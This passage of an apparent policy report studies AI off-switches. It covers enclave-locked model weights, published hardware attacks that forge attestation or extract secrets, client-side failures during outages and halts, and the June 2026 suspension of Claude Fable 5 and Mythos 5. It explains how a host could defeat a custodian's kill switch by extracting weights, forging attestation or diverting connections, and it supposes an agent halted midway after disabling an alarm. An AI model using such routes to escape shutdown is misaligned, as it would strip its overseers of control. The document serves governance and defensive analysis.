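None of this affects an unencrypted copy outside the enclave, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the arrangement. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock within the weights for this case. The method, AdaLoc, removes a small set of influential weights and keeps them separately as a key. Without them, accuracy on a 100-category image test fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. Earlier locks of this kind could fail when the owner updated the model, leaving the locked model with accuracy as high as 87.01% on the same test. AdaLoc limits all updates to the removed weights, so the lock keeps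 working. It would make a leaked backup useless, but a host that broke into a running enclave would find the missing weights there too. Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on image classifiers and on language models such as BERT, which are far smaller than the models served today.

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 broke

The Future of Life Institute wanted AIGovTool to have an off-switch that the host could not remove. The switch is part of the enclave's program, so a host can escape it by extracting the weights and running them elsewhere, or by tricking the custodian into sending them to a program without a switch. Enclave hardware is supposed to prevent extraction by keeping memory secret, and to prevent deception by producing accurate attestation reports. Researchers repeatedly broke both guarantees in 2025 and 2026.

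Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke the secrecy of Intel SGX, the technology used in AIGovTool's demonstration. Intel acknowledges that both can expose attestation keys, which a host could use to sign false reports. A third attack, TEE.fail, was published that October and works on newer machines. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attack takes about three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the operating system. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's GPU protection was vulnerable because it relies on an Intel or AMD enclave for the machine's attestation.

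*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the hardware also lacks a guarantee of freshness, meaning that the processor can confirm that the contents of memory are properly encrypted but not that they are current. The researchers forged attestation on Intel's TDX, so that a program of the attacker's choice passed as the approved one. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs software control of the server and one brief visit to it, with equipment costing under $200.

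Freshness matters particularly for erasure because a processor that cannot distinguish old memory contents from new ones cannot confirm that an overwrite took effect. AegisProto overwrites the adapter with zeros and then issues its marker, so a program that follows the protocol on compromised hardware might send a valid receipt while the adapter survives. This is an inference from the missing freshness guarantee. The published demonstrations had other targets, and no one has shown that such an attack works on PKUS.

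RAND's guide to enclaves repeats one vendor's claim that they are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chipmakers do not promise this. In response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access and that it did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's position did not change after *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel did recommend a stronger integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestation on TDX even with its cryptographic integrity mode on.

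AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which rules out any mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another attack. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls a further physical attack out of scope and still lists firmware updates against it from December 2025.

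Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious cloud host to read and alter protected memory and forge attestation using only software. AMD treated this one as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates. A custodian can respond by refusing keys to machines with old firmware, as long as the version in the attestation report is accurate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) casts doubt on that for the first generation of SEV-SNP chips. It describes how the root secret behind their attestation keys was extracted, also without physical access. Excluding that generation would be safer. The processor in the PKUS experiments is older still, and its form of AMD's protection has no defence against a host that reinstalls outdated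 firmware.

### Which hosts the switch still binds

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the same cloud company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages it, and that an enclave's security depends on trusting the company with the hardware but not with the software. The switch therefore works best when the host rents its machines from somebody else. For example, a hospital that runs a leased model on a large cloud controls the software around the enclave but has no physical access to the machines. To remove the switch, it would need an unpatched software flaw or help from the cloud company's staff.

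Even then, the custodian has to know where the enclave is. Ordinary attestation identifies the program and shows that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't show whose building the chip is in. The hospital could buy a server, compromise it on its own premises and present it as one of the cloud company's machines. An attacker can also divert a connection without the custodian noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that connections made with attested TLS, the protocol AIGovTool relies on, could be diverted from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

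Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation managing a machine should sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. A custodian would check the usual attestation, then confirm that the identifier matches one on a certificate from a cloud company it trusts. In a prototype this added about five milliseconds. If the organisation sells a machine or discovers a compromise, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. Sakurai considers robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026, so a custodian who leases out a model now should probably insist on this kind of check.

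Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it, so it offers no protection if that organisation is the adversary. A hospital with a server in its own basement has all the access that the physical attacks require. The switch may still be enough there, even if a determined host might defeat it, because most hospitals lack the skill to attack their supplier, have little reason to, and could hardly explain an attack as an accident.

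The switch gives little protection against a cloud company determined to keep the model, and less against a government. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities among the ways an attacker might reach a machine. A state can arrange all of these on its own territory, long before any dispute. Once it has extracted the weights, no later refusal or erasure will affect its copy. The Future of Life Institute's example of leasing advanced models to allied countries is therefore among the hardest cases for this kind of switch. To be able to stop an ally from using a model, a custodian would have to keep the machines in a building the ally does not control, and the ally would then lose much of the benefit of hosting the model itself.

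## What clients experience when a hosted model stops

Deliberate halts of large hosted models are rare, but outages happen every week and cause many of the same failures in client software. Outages are milder because they usually affect only some requests and the operator's engineers are trying to end them.

### Outages at OpenAI and Cloudflare

Late on 9 June 2025, an automatic operating system update on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted a networking program, which conflicted with another on the same machines. According to OpenAI's report on the outage, this removed the network routes from a significant number of servers. Their GPUs apparently still worked, but queries could not reach them.

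Errors were still near 5% two hours later, while OpenAI rebalanced its remaining capacity. The error rate peaked between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. Pacific time, at about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests to the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. The main API models were working by 9:40 a.m., the whole API by 12:30 p.m. and everything else by 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the outage began. OpenAI published error rates but no count of the people affected.

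Two weeks later, a faulty routing rule sent requests for chat answers to the wrong service. Most of these requests failed for 13 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Engineers ended this outage by removing one rule, whereas in the earlier one they had to reinstall the software on the disconnected machines and lacked emergency tools for restoring the network quickly. A custodian who expects to restart a model soon should therefore prefer to halt it by changing a route rather than by disconnecting machines, which may also cut off the people who would repair them.

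On 26 and 27 March 2026, a network fault disrupted Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic responded by moving the affected work to healthy infrastructure, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a copy of the company's own explanation. A host with spare machines could do the same after a halt that stopped only some of its machines.

A failure at a company that neither owns nor hosts a model can also make the model unreachable. Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted requests. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases doubled the size of a file its software uses to recognise bots. The software could handle at most 200 entries and failed when it loaded the larger file. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first failures to about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal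 by 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, observed that affected services returned server errors rather than just losing their connections. A client of a model behind Cloudflare could have received such an error while the model was running normally.

The symptoms led Cloudflare's own engineers to suspect an attack, and they took about two hours to become confident of the cause. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down at the same time by coincidence. A client outside the company would have had even less chance of finding the cause. Cloudflare later announced that it would build more kill switches for individual features. Turning off the bot filter with such a switch might have kept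 the rest of the traffic moving.

### How often models stop, and for how long

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 incident reports on eight services, published by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI by the end of August 2024. For the four most popular services, the median incident lasted about an hour, and the next one typically began about two days later.

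| Service | Median time to resolve | Median time between incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 1.99 days |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.09 days |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days |

More than 90% of incidents at each company ended within ten hours. The rest tended to last much longer, which is useful to a client that cannot tell a crash from a deliberate halt. At OpenAI, 7.66% of incidents lasted more than ten hours and 6.03% lasted more than a day. An incident that had already lasted ten hours therefore had a probability of

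6.03 / 7.66 = 0.79

of lasting more than a day. For Anthropic the figure was 82%. A client can reasonably wait for the first hour or so, but after ten hours it should assume that the model will still be missing tomorrow.

Clients can expect little help from the operator in making this judgement. Only about 6% of the reports included a later explanation of the cause. During a three-hour ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints began rising about 26 minutes before OpenAI recorded starting its investigation. OpenAI then took 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the fault and ten minutes to deploy a fix.

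*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) is a newer and broader record, a registry of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions to developers' services at 17 model companies, each lasting between one hour and one day. Anthropic had 303 of these, totalling 838 hours (an average of 2.8 hours each), and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours (an average of 5.1). Leaving out incidents shorter than an hour raises both averages. About 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud supplier, 20% with a change to software or settings and 19% with too much demand.

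User complaints give a rough idea of how many people notice an outage. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network analysis company Ookla counted 3.7 million complaints in the United States between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Across four major AI apps, the number of days on which an app received more than ten times its usual complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Most people who lose service probably never file a complaint, so the number affected is probably larger.

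### What the client's program receives

Programs usually reach a hosted model through HTTP, the web's protocol, and every HTTP reply begins with a three-digit status code. 200 means success, 400 to 499 mean a problem with the request, and 500 to 599 mean a problem at the server. What the program receives when a model is halted depends largely on where along the request's path the halt occurs.

| What the program receives | Usual meaning | A halt that could cause it |
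|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | The machine is up, but nothing is accepting requests | The host stops the gateway |
| No reply before the time limit | The request or the answer is lost, or the server is stuck | Somebody cuts the network or the power |
| 401 or 403 | The key is invalid or lacks permission | The provider revokes the key |
| 404 | No model has that name | The provider removes the model |
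| 429 | The caller has exceeded a limit | The provider throttles the account |
| 500, 503, 504 or 529 | Server fault, unavailability, timeout or overload | The copies stop behind a working gateway |
| 200, then a broken answer | The answer began but did not finish | A copy stops partway through |

A program whose connection is refused gets an error in a few milliseconds, but one that receives no reply must wait until its timeout expires. Developers often set long timeouts because models can take minutes to answer, so a program that allows ten minutes for each answer may take ten minutes to detect that the model has stopped.

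A client can easily miss that an answer was cut off halfway. The server sends the status code before the answer, so Anthropic's *HTTP errors* warns developers that an error can follow a 200 status code. Suppose a pharmacist's software requests a list of drugs that interact with a prescription, and the model stops after naming three of five. If the software checks only the status code, it will display the three as a complete list. It should also check that the answer finished normally.

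Some services return misleading codes even when nothing has interrupted the answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that failures very commonly arrived with a 200 status code and either an empty answer or an error message in place of the answer. 500 errors with no explanation beyond "unknown error" were also very common. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that providers differ, and they do not publish how many errors of each kind they saw. Checking for empty answers is still sound practice, because it takes a program little computation.

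Few clients could recognise a deliberate halt from the codes in the table. HTTP has two codes that fit better, 410 for something permanently removed and 451 for something unavailable for legal reasons. A custodian could have its gateway return one of these with a sentence of explanation, but only if the halt leaves the gateway running.

### How one request becomes 27

Client software commonly retries failed requests. According to Anthropic, its software kit for developers automatically retries requests twice by default after lost connections, rate limits and server errors, making three attempts in all. If the kit sits beneath a company gateway that also tries three times, and the gateway sits beneath an agent that does the same, one request becomes 27 attempts (3 × 3 × 3) when every attempt fails.

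An engineer writing on DZone, a website for programmers, describes how retries overwhelmed an inventory service that had only become slow. The layers above it timed out and retried, turning one user click into nine to 27 calls and causing a partial outage. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascading failure as one that grows through positive feedback, which here came from the retries.

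A complete halt multiplies requests far more than an ordinary outage does. Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, and assume that each attempt fails independently of the others. The client makes a second attempt only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on up to 27. The average number of attempts per request is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶ = (1 − *p*²⁷) / (1 − *p*)

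when *p* is less than 1, and 27 when every attempt fails.

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 35%, the peak for ChatGPT in June 2025 | 1.54 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100%, a complete halt | 27 |

Because the model has stopped, the extra requests fall on whatever is still running, such as the gateway and the login system, and they can obstruct a restart. After Cloudflare corrected its faulty file, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overwhelmed its customer control panel between 14:40 and 15:30, until engineers added capacity. A custodian lifting a halt would do better to readmit clients in stages. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends discarding some traffic, including retries, before it reaches an overloaded service.

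Clients can limit the damage by capping their retries. The programming blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries per operation across the entire stack, so if the software kit retries three times, the gateway and the agent should not retry at all. According to the blog, retries can also use up a client's own allowance, so that an agent competes with itself for quota for the rest of its session. Clients can also set a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, a program that normally sends 1,000 requests a minute sends at most 1,100 a minute.

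Google also wants every client to wait longer after each failure, plus a random amount. A program might pause for about one second, then two, four and eight. Without the random part, a thousand programs that failed at the same instant would all retry at once. These delays suit a fault that lasts seconds or minutes. During a halt that lasts days, they only make the useless requests less frequent, and the program still needs a way to stop retrying.

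### Circuit breakers and fallback

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. It might open after five failures in a row, reject all requests for 30 seconds, and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes and normal service resumes. If a program handles 100 requests a minute, a breaker would let it send only two tests a minute during a complete halt, instead of as many as 2,700 attempts, and its users would get an immediate refusal instead of a long wait. But a breaker that counts only error codes will stay closed if the service reports its failures with status 200, the HTTP code for success.

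An open breaker can also switch the program to a fallback. The simplest fallback is the same model on another host, but this fails if the custodian stops the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The client then needs a different company's model or people who can do the work.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that one company's service can back up another's. Their counts support this for programs that use the APIs. OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. The evidence is weaker for the chatbots, because ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's 29 outage days (24%), compared with 11% of all the days studied. The difference could be due to chance, given the small numbers, or to both companies having more incidents on weekdays. ChatGPT had no outage on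 the other 22 days, so it would still have been a useful backup.

The fallback also needs enough capacity for the extra requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of methods for governing AI models in use, reports that Anthropic allows its newest customers only 50 requests a minute and its largest ordinary customers up to 4,000. A company that has barely used its backup account might discover this limit only when it needs the account. Anthropic can also reject requests from a customer whose traffic rises sharply. It advises customers to increase their use gradually, but a client whose main model has just stopped can't do that. If a popular model disappeared, many of its clients would turn to the same few alternatives within minutes, and ordinary outages reveal little about how well those alternatives would handle the load.

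Even a fallback model with the same name may behave differently. Li and colleagues found that hosts of the same open-weight model differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in the interfaces they supported. Of the 18 providers they tested, an average of 12.2 offered a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. A program written for Anthropic's interface therefore has fewer hosts to switch to without code changes. Hosts can also compress a model to save money or add their own safety rules, and the model's name does not indicate either change.

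The most dangerous fallback keeps returning plausible answers of lower quality. During Cloudflare's outage, for example, customers on its newer system received errors, but the older system gave every visitor a bot score of zero without showing an error. Websites that used this score to block likely bots turned away large numbers of real people. An AI service that switches to a weaker model could do similar harm. If a bank's assistant begins to misread contracts, staff may not connect this with a halt at a company they have never dealt with.

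Safety checks can disappear in the same way. According to Ansari, Anthropic enforces its harmful-content policy on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a separate moderation service that the client's program has to call. A program built around Claude may not make that call, so if it switches to an OpenAI model, it could lose a check that its developers did not know they relied on.

A client can reduce the risks of switching to a fallback model by testing it on real work beforehand, recording which model produced each answer, and telling users when a substitute is in use. Some tasks should have no automatic fallback. For example, if a prescription-checking service is down, a pharmacist is better served by a message saying so than by results from a model that nobody has tested on prescriptions.

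### Agents that stop halfway

When a hosted model stops partway through a task, a chatbot user is left with an incomplete answer, but an agent may leave half-finished work in other people's systems. Suppose a company's agent is moving customer records to a new database. It disables an alarm that the move would trigger, copies 600 of 1,000 records, and starts a program that deletes the originals. Then the custodian halts the model. The agent can no longer make decisions, but the alarm stays off and the deletion program keeps running with nobody watching, even though 400 records have no copy.

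Programs can keep running after the models that helped write them stop. Wu studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to about 67% of its usual level. During outage hours, one common type of automated trade continued at 99% of its usual rate. The blockchain does not record who uses AI, so Wu infers the connection from the timing. These trading programs are ordinary code, not AI agents, but an agent can write and start one, and halting the agent's model would not stop the program.

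An agent's credentials also remain valid after its model is halted. The keys that let it read email, spend money or change a database come from the services it uses, and they work until they expire or somebody cancels them. Similarly, in Cloudflare's outage, most people could not log in through the company's access service, but sessions that were already open continued. If the agent's harness switches to another model, the agent can continue with the same keys.

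Whether an interrupted agent should continue depends on how far its task had got. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, resends a request after failures that include server errors before the answer begins, and errors after the model has finished thinking but before it has started any text or any instruction to act. At these points the agent can repeat the request without repeating an action. Retrying later is riskier. If an agent sends a payment and loses its record of doing so, it may pay again when restarted. Many payment systems guard against this by letting the sender attach a unique label to each payment and ignoring a second one with the same label.

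An agent that switches to another company's model in the middle of a task will probably have to leave the saved reasoning behind. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning so that they can recognise it when the client sends it back. Anthropic's signatures work on every platform that serves Claude, and some of Google's models reject a request if a required signature is missing. Without the saved reasoning, the record passed to the new model would show that the alarm was off, but perhaps not that the old model had planned to switch it back on.

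It helps to save progress frequently and to use what Ansari calls "draft-first writes", where the agent prepares its changes as a draft and the system applies them only at the end. If a halt comes before then, the draft will be unfinished but the database will be intact.

The custodian often cannot clean up after an agent, because the agent's tools run on the client's machines. Of the four providers in Ansari's survey, only OpenAI supplies a ready-made isolated environment for running tools, and the other three expect customers to arrange their own. The client should therefore keep a list of each agent's credentials and running programs, and be able to revoke the credentials and stop the programs without the model's help. A client that trusts the agent can let the current step finish before the halt. If the client suspects that the agent is doing harm, it should revoke the credentials immediately,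 even though repairs will then take longer.

### Throttling, suspension and retirement

Providers already withdraw models from customers in less abrupt ways. Ansari uses "off-switch" to cover limiting a customer's requests, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform.

| Action | Who loses service | Time to prepare | What the program usually receives |
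|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | One customer, in part | Little or none | Answers up to the limit, then 429 |
| Suspension | One customer | Little or none | 401 or 403 |
| Retirement | Everyone using one version | The notice period | Normal answers until the date, then 404 |
| Abrupt halt | Everyone using the model | None | Anything from a timeout to a broken answer |

Anthropic's usage policy allows its safeguards team to throttle, then suspend and finally terminate the access of a customer who breaks the rules. OpenAI announces retirements by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to move to another model. Amazon offers customers help with the move. OpenAI planned a gentler shutdown for Evals, its platform for testing models, which was to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and close on 30 November. This gave customers a month to retrieve old results, while preventing them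 from starting work that the closure would interrupt. A similar stage for agents would let them finish current tasks but not accept new ones.

Clients may not move in time even when they are given notice. Li and colleagues found that older models kept substantial traffic after their successors appeared. They suggest that companies stay with a version they have tested, and they warn that removing an older model can affect more traffic than its age would suggest. Some clients will probably first learn that a model has been retired when a request returns a 404 error. These clients still have a successor to move to and the provider's migration instructions.

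Ansari rates the off-switch as deployable today, but the rating requires only that some commercial version exists. The procedures Ansari describes either act on one customer at a time or give everyone notice. None explains how a provider would stop a model for all its customers at once, what their programs would receive, or how the provider would restore their access. A provider that had to do this would probably combine its existing controls for billing, abuse and maintenance, and its clients would have to infer what had happened from the error codes.

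## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers, three days after releasing them. The US Department of Commerce had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

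### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement took effect immediately and covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

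Both models were off within hours. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, is timed 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of the notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is timed 1:26 a.m. Neither copy shows a time zone. Anthropic posted its notice about three and a half hours after the letter arrived if the times are in UTC, or about seven and a half hours after if they are Eastern. The models may have stopped somewhat before the notices appeared. Amazon's notice followed Anthropic's by 36 minutes, whereas Anthropic's routine repair of September 2025 took two weeks to reach Amazon's platform, so an emergency halt can reach another platform much faster than ordinary maintenance.

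The models came back in stages.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First letter from Commerce | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers | The same organisations |
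| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 | The general public, at first on Anthropic's own platforms | The same organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

In the second letter, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

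The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government was deciding about users as well as models. It could name a few organisations that defend critical infrastructure and vet each one, which it couldn't do for the users of a public product.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on both models. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait slightly longer than Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other partners, including the international ones. Export controls no longer blocked their access, so their wait seems to have resulted from what Anthropic and the government had agreed.

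### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the legal status of the person sending each query. It said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the directive, points out that people register for an AI service with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. The service can also see an IP address, which gives a rough location, but a commercial VPN easily disguises it.

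Even knowing users' locations accurately would not have been enough, because the letter covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Checking passports would also have led to mistakes, because the export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign. An Indian engineer with a green card could have used Fable 5, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not have. Anthropic would have had to check immigration papers for a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

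Many queries also reach the model without any person logging in to Anthropic. The National Law Review lists calls from programs, internal company tools, autonomous agents and services that other companies build on Claude. Suppose 500 engineers at an American bank use a programming tool with a single key. Anthropic sees the bank's key on every query, and only the bank knows that 40 of the engineers are foreign nationals. If the bank bought the tool from a software vendor, Anthropic might see only the vendor's key. Anthropic later acknowledged in the prospectus for its stock market listing that how it verifies customers varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

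The bank could have identified its foreign staff itself. A company gateway like PayPal's identifies each caller, and the personnel department knows which employees need visas. Anthropic might then have restored service to customers who promised to block their foreign staff. Arranging this would have taken days or weeks, and Anthropic would have had to rely on those promises to comply with an order addressed to Anthropic.

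The second letter avoided the problem by granting access to whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Account-level controls can easily tell organisations apart. If Commerce had written the first letter this way, Anthropic could have kept both models running for approved customers, although someone would first have had to list those customers.

### Who could stop the models and who could restart them

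The government had legal power over both models but no technical control. Anthropic and the cloud companies switched the models off. The four roles divide differently for the people the letter covered than for everyone else.

| Role | Access by foreign nationals | Access by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the halt | The Commerce Department | Anthropic, to make sure it complied |
| Gave the order | Lutnick, by letter to Anthropic | Anthropic, which also asked AWS to act |
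| Carried it out | Anthropic on its own platforms, AWS on Amazon's | The same companies |
| Could restart | The same companies, once Commerce agreed | The same companies, once they could identify these users |

Amazon said in its notice that it halted access because Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke it for all users in all regions. Google and Microsoft must have done something similar, because Anthropic named their platforms among those where it still had to restore Fable 5.

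Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, later sued the government over the order. Legion claims in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic took "no independent action" and only obeyed a command. This is fair about Legion's developers in Canada, whom the letter plainly covered. But the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff. Anthropic chose to do that because it saw no other way to comply in time.

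It is less clear who in the government made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about it at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

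Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said that none had to. Commerce could therefore stop the models alone and within a day, but the ordinary legal route to restarting them was an export licence application, which the departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review too. That route proved unnecessary because Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement after negotiations. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard by then, and it publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious misuse and computing power for testing.

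Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the order, and its cloud division both served the models and helped switch them off. Amazon was also one of Anthropic's biggest investors and had already invested about $8 billion in the company, according to Fortune (2026).

### What clients experienced

Clients often can't tell whether a halted model has crashed, but in this case they could find out the same evening. Anthropic published a statement explaining the halt and linked to it from its status page, and both Anthropic and AWS told customers that all other models were working. The copies of both notices rate the incident as "Minor", and the AWS one lists it under Northern Virginia, although the halt applied in every region. Client software that watched only for serious incidents, or only for those in its own region, could have missed it.

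The evidence about what client programs received is poor. Only *Export Controls Block Fable 5*, an AI-generated page posted by lzwjava, quotes an error. It reports that Claude Code showed a 404 error with a message that Fable 5 was unavailable and that the user should switch to Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper Claude model. That reply would be sensible, and it fits a halt in which the provider removes the model's name and leaves its gateway running.

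If the error was a 404, it probably spared Anthropic a surge of retries, because its software development kit does not automatically retry requests when a model is missing. But a client program would have stopped working until somebody changed the model name in its settings, unless its developers had already prepared a fallback. There is no sign that Anthropic silently sent Fable's queries to Opus 4.8. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions what happened to requests in progress or to agents halfway through a task.

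Some companies may have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it or even heard of it. Software often refers to a model by an alias, such as "latest", which the provider or a gateway points to the newest version. A company whose alias moved to Fable 5 on 9 June would have lost the model on 12 June. The National Law Review advised companies to search their model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still led to either model, and to ask vendors whether they might still be sending traffic there. It also suggested recording when access ended and which model took over. This legal advice, given during the halt, doesn't show how many companies had such aliases or rules, or what went wrong when they failed.

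Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement. It had come out in late May at half the price of Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Most clients' programs must have been running on it or on something older a week before. Still, The National Law Review warned that a company might have to review its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any industry requirements before switching. No public figures show how many clients switched to Opus 4.8, how many went to another company's model and how many waited.

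The halt came three days after the launch, so it shows little about what happens when clients depend on an established model. Few companies can have moved important work to Fable 5 in that time. If the letter had named Opus 4.8 and the models before it, clients would have lost models they had spent months building around.

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion, which depends on Anthropic's models and was building Fable 5 into its products. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors. Press reports of the complaint give no sum of money. Legion's claim of irreparable harm looks exaggerated, because Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 for Legion's competitors too and the older Claude models still worked. Legion could have fallen behind a rival that used another company's best model, but it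 would have had to show that such a rival existed.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Axios reports that the suspension weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities but gives no measure of the effect.

Anthropic had planned to give individual subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks, until 22 June, but the halt ended their access after less than four days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in subscriptions again for a week, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit.

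Anthropic hasn't published its own loss from the suspension. In its prospectus, the company lists the suspension among government actions that could hurt the business and warns that something similar could happen again, but the account in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for the loss. Total revenue doesn't show the loss either. It rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Nearly all of the halt fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue might have been higher without the halt, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more Fable 5 would have earned.

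When the service returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks more requests, including some harmless ones during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A client that uses Fable 5 for debugging may therefore get more of its answers from the older model than it did before the halt.

### How serious the bypass was

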